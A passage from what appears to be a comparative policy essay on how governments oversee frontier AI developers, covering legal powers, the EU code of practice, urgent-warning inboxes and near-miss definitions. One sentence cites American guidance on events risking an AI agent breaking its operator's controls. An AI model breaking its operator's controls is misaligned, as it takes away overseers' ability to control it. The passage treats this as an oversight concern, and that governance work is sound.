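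But a government can be fully bound by law and still protect nobody. Canada's directive covers only the government's own software, so in the hospital case it would give Ottawa no power over the foreign developer. Just Security concedes that middle powers cannot regulate foreign laboratories. Canada therefore gets credit on the Just Security scale partly for restraining powers it barely has. Official discretion in the United States has its dangers, but it at least allowed officials to restrict access to a model they considered too dangerous.

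The argument works better if we also ask how much power each government has. The EU has considerable power over developers and must use it under published rules. The United States and China also have considerable power, but with weaker limits on how officials use it. Britain, Canada and Singapore have few powers specific to frontier developers, so respect for legal procedure cannot make up for what their laws leave out.

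### What comparison can still do

A single case can show that an arrangement is feasible. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access to frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still signed its code of practice. This shows officials elsewhere that such a power does not necessarily drive every leading developer away. The case does not yet show that European testing prevents harm, because the record is too short.

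Comparison also helps reveal failures, because a fault in one country gives others something specific to check. Australian officials lost time because an urgent warning arrived in a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Any of the six governments could find out within an hour whether a foreign developer with an urgent warning would have a better address than that.

Officials can also find new options in other countries' rules. British ministers, who are still deciding how to define a near miss, could start from the American guidance, which covers events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an AI agent breaking its operator's controls. They could also consider Singapore's two-hour deadline for critical infrastructure. They could use either without concluding that the United States or Singapore is better prepared overall. They could try both in an exercise by sending a mock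 warning on a Friday night and timing how long it took to reach someone who could act on it.
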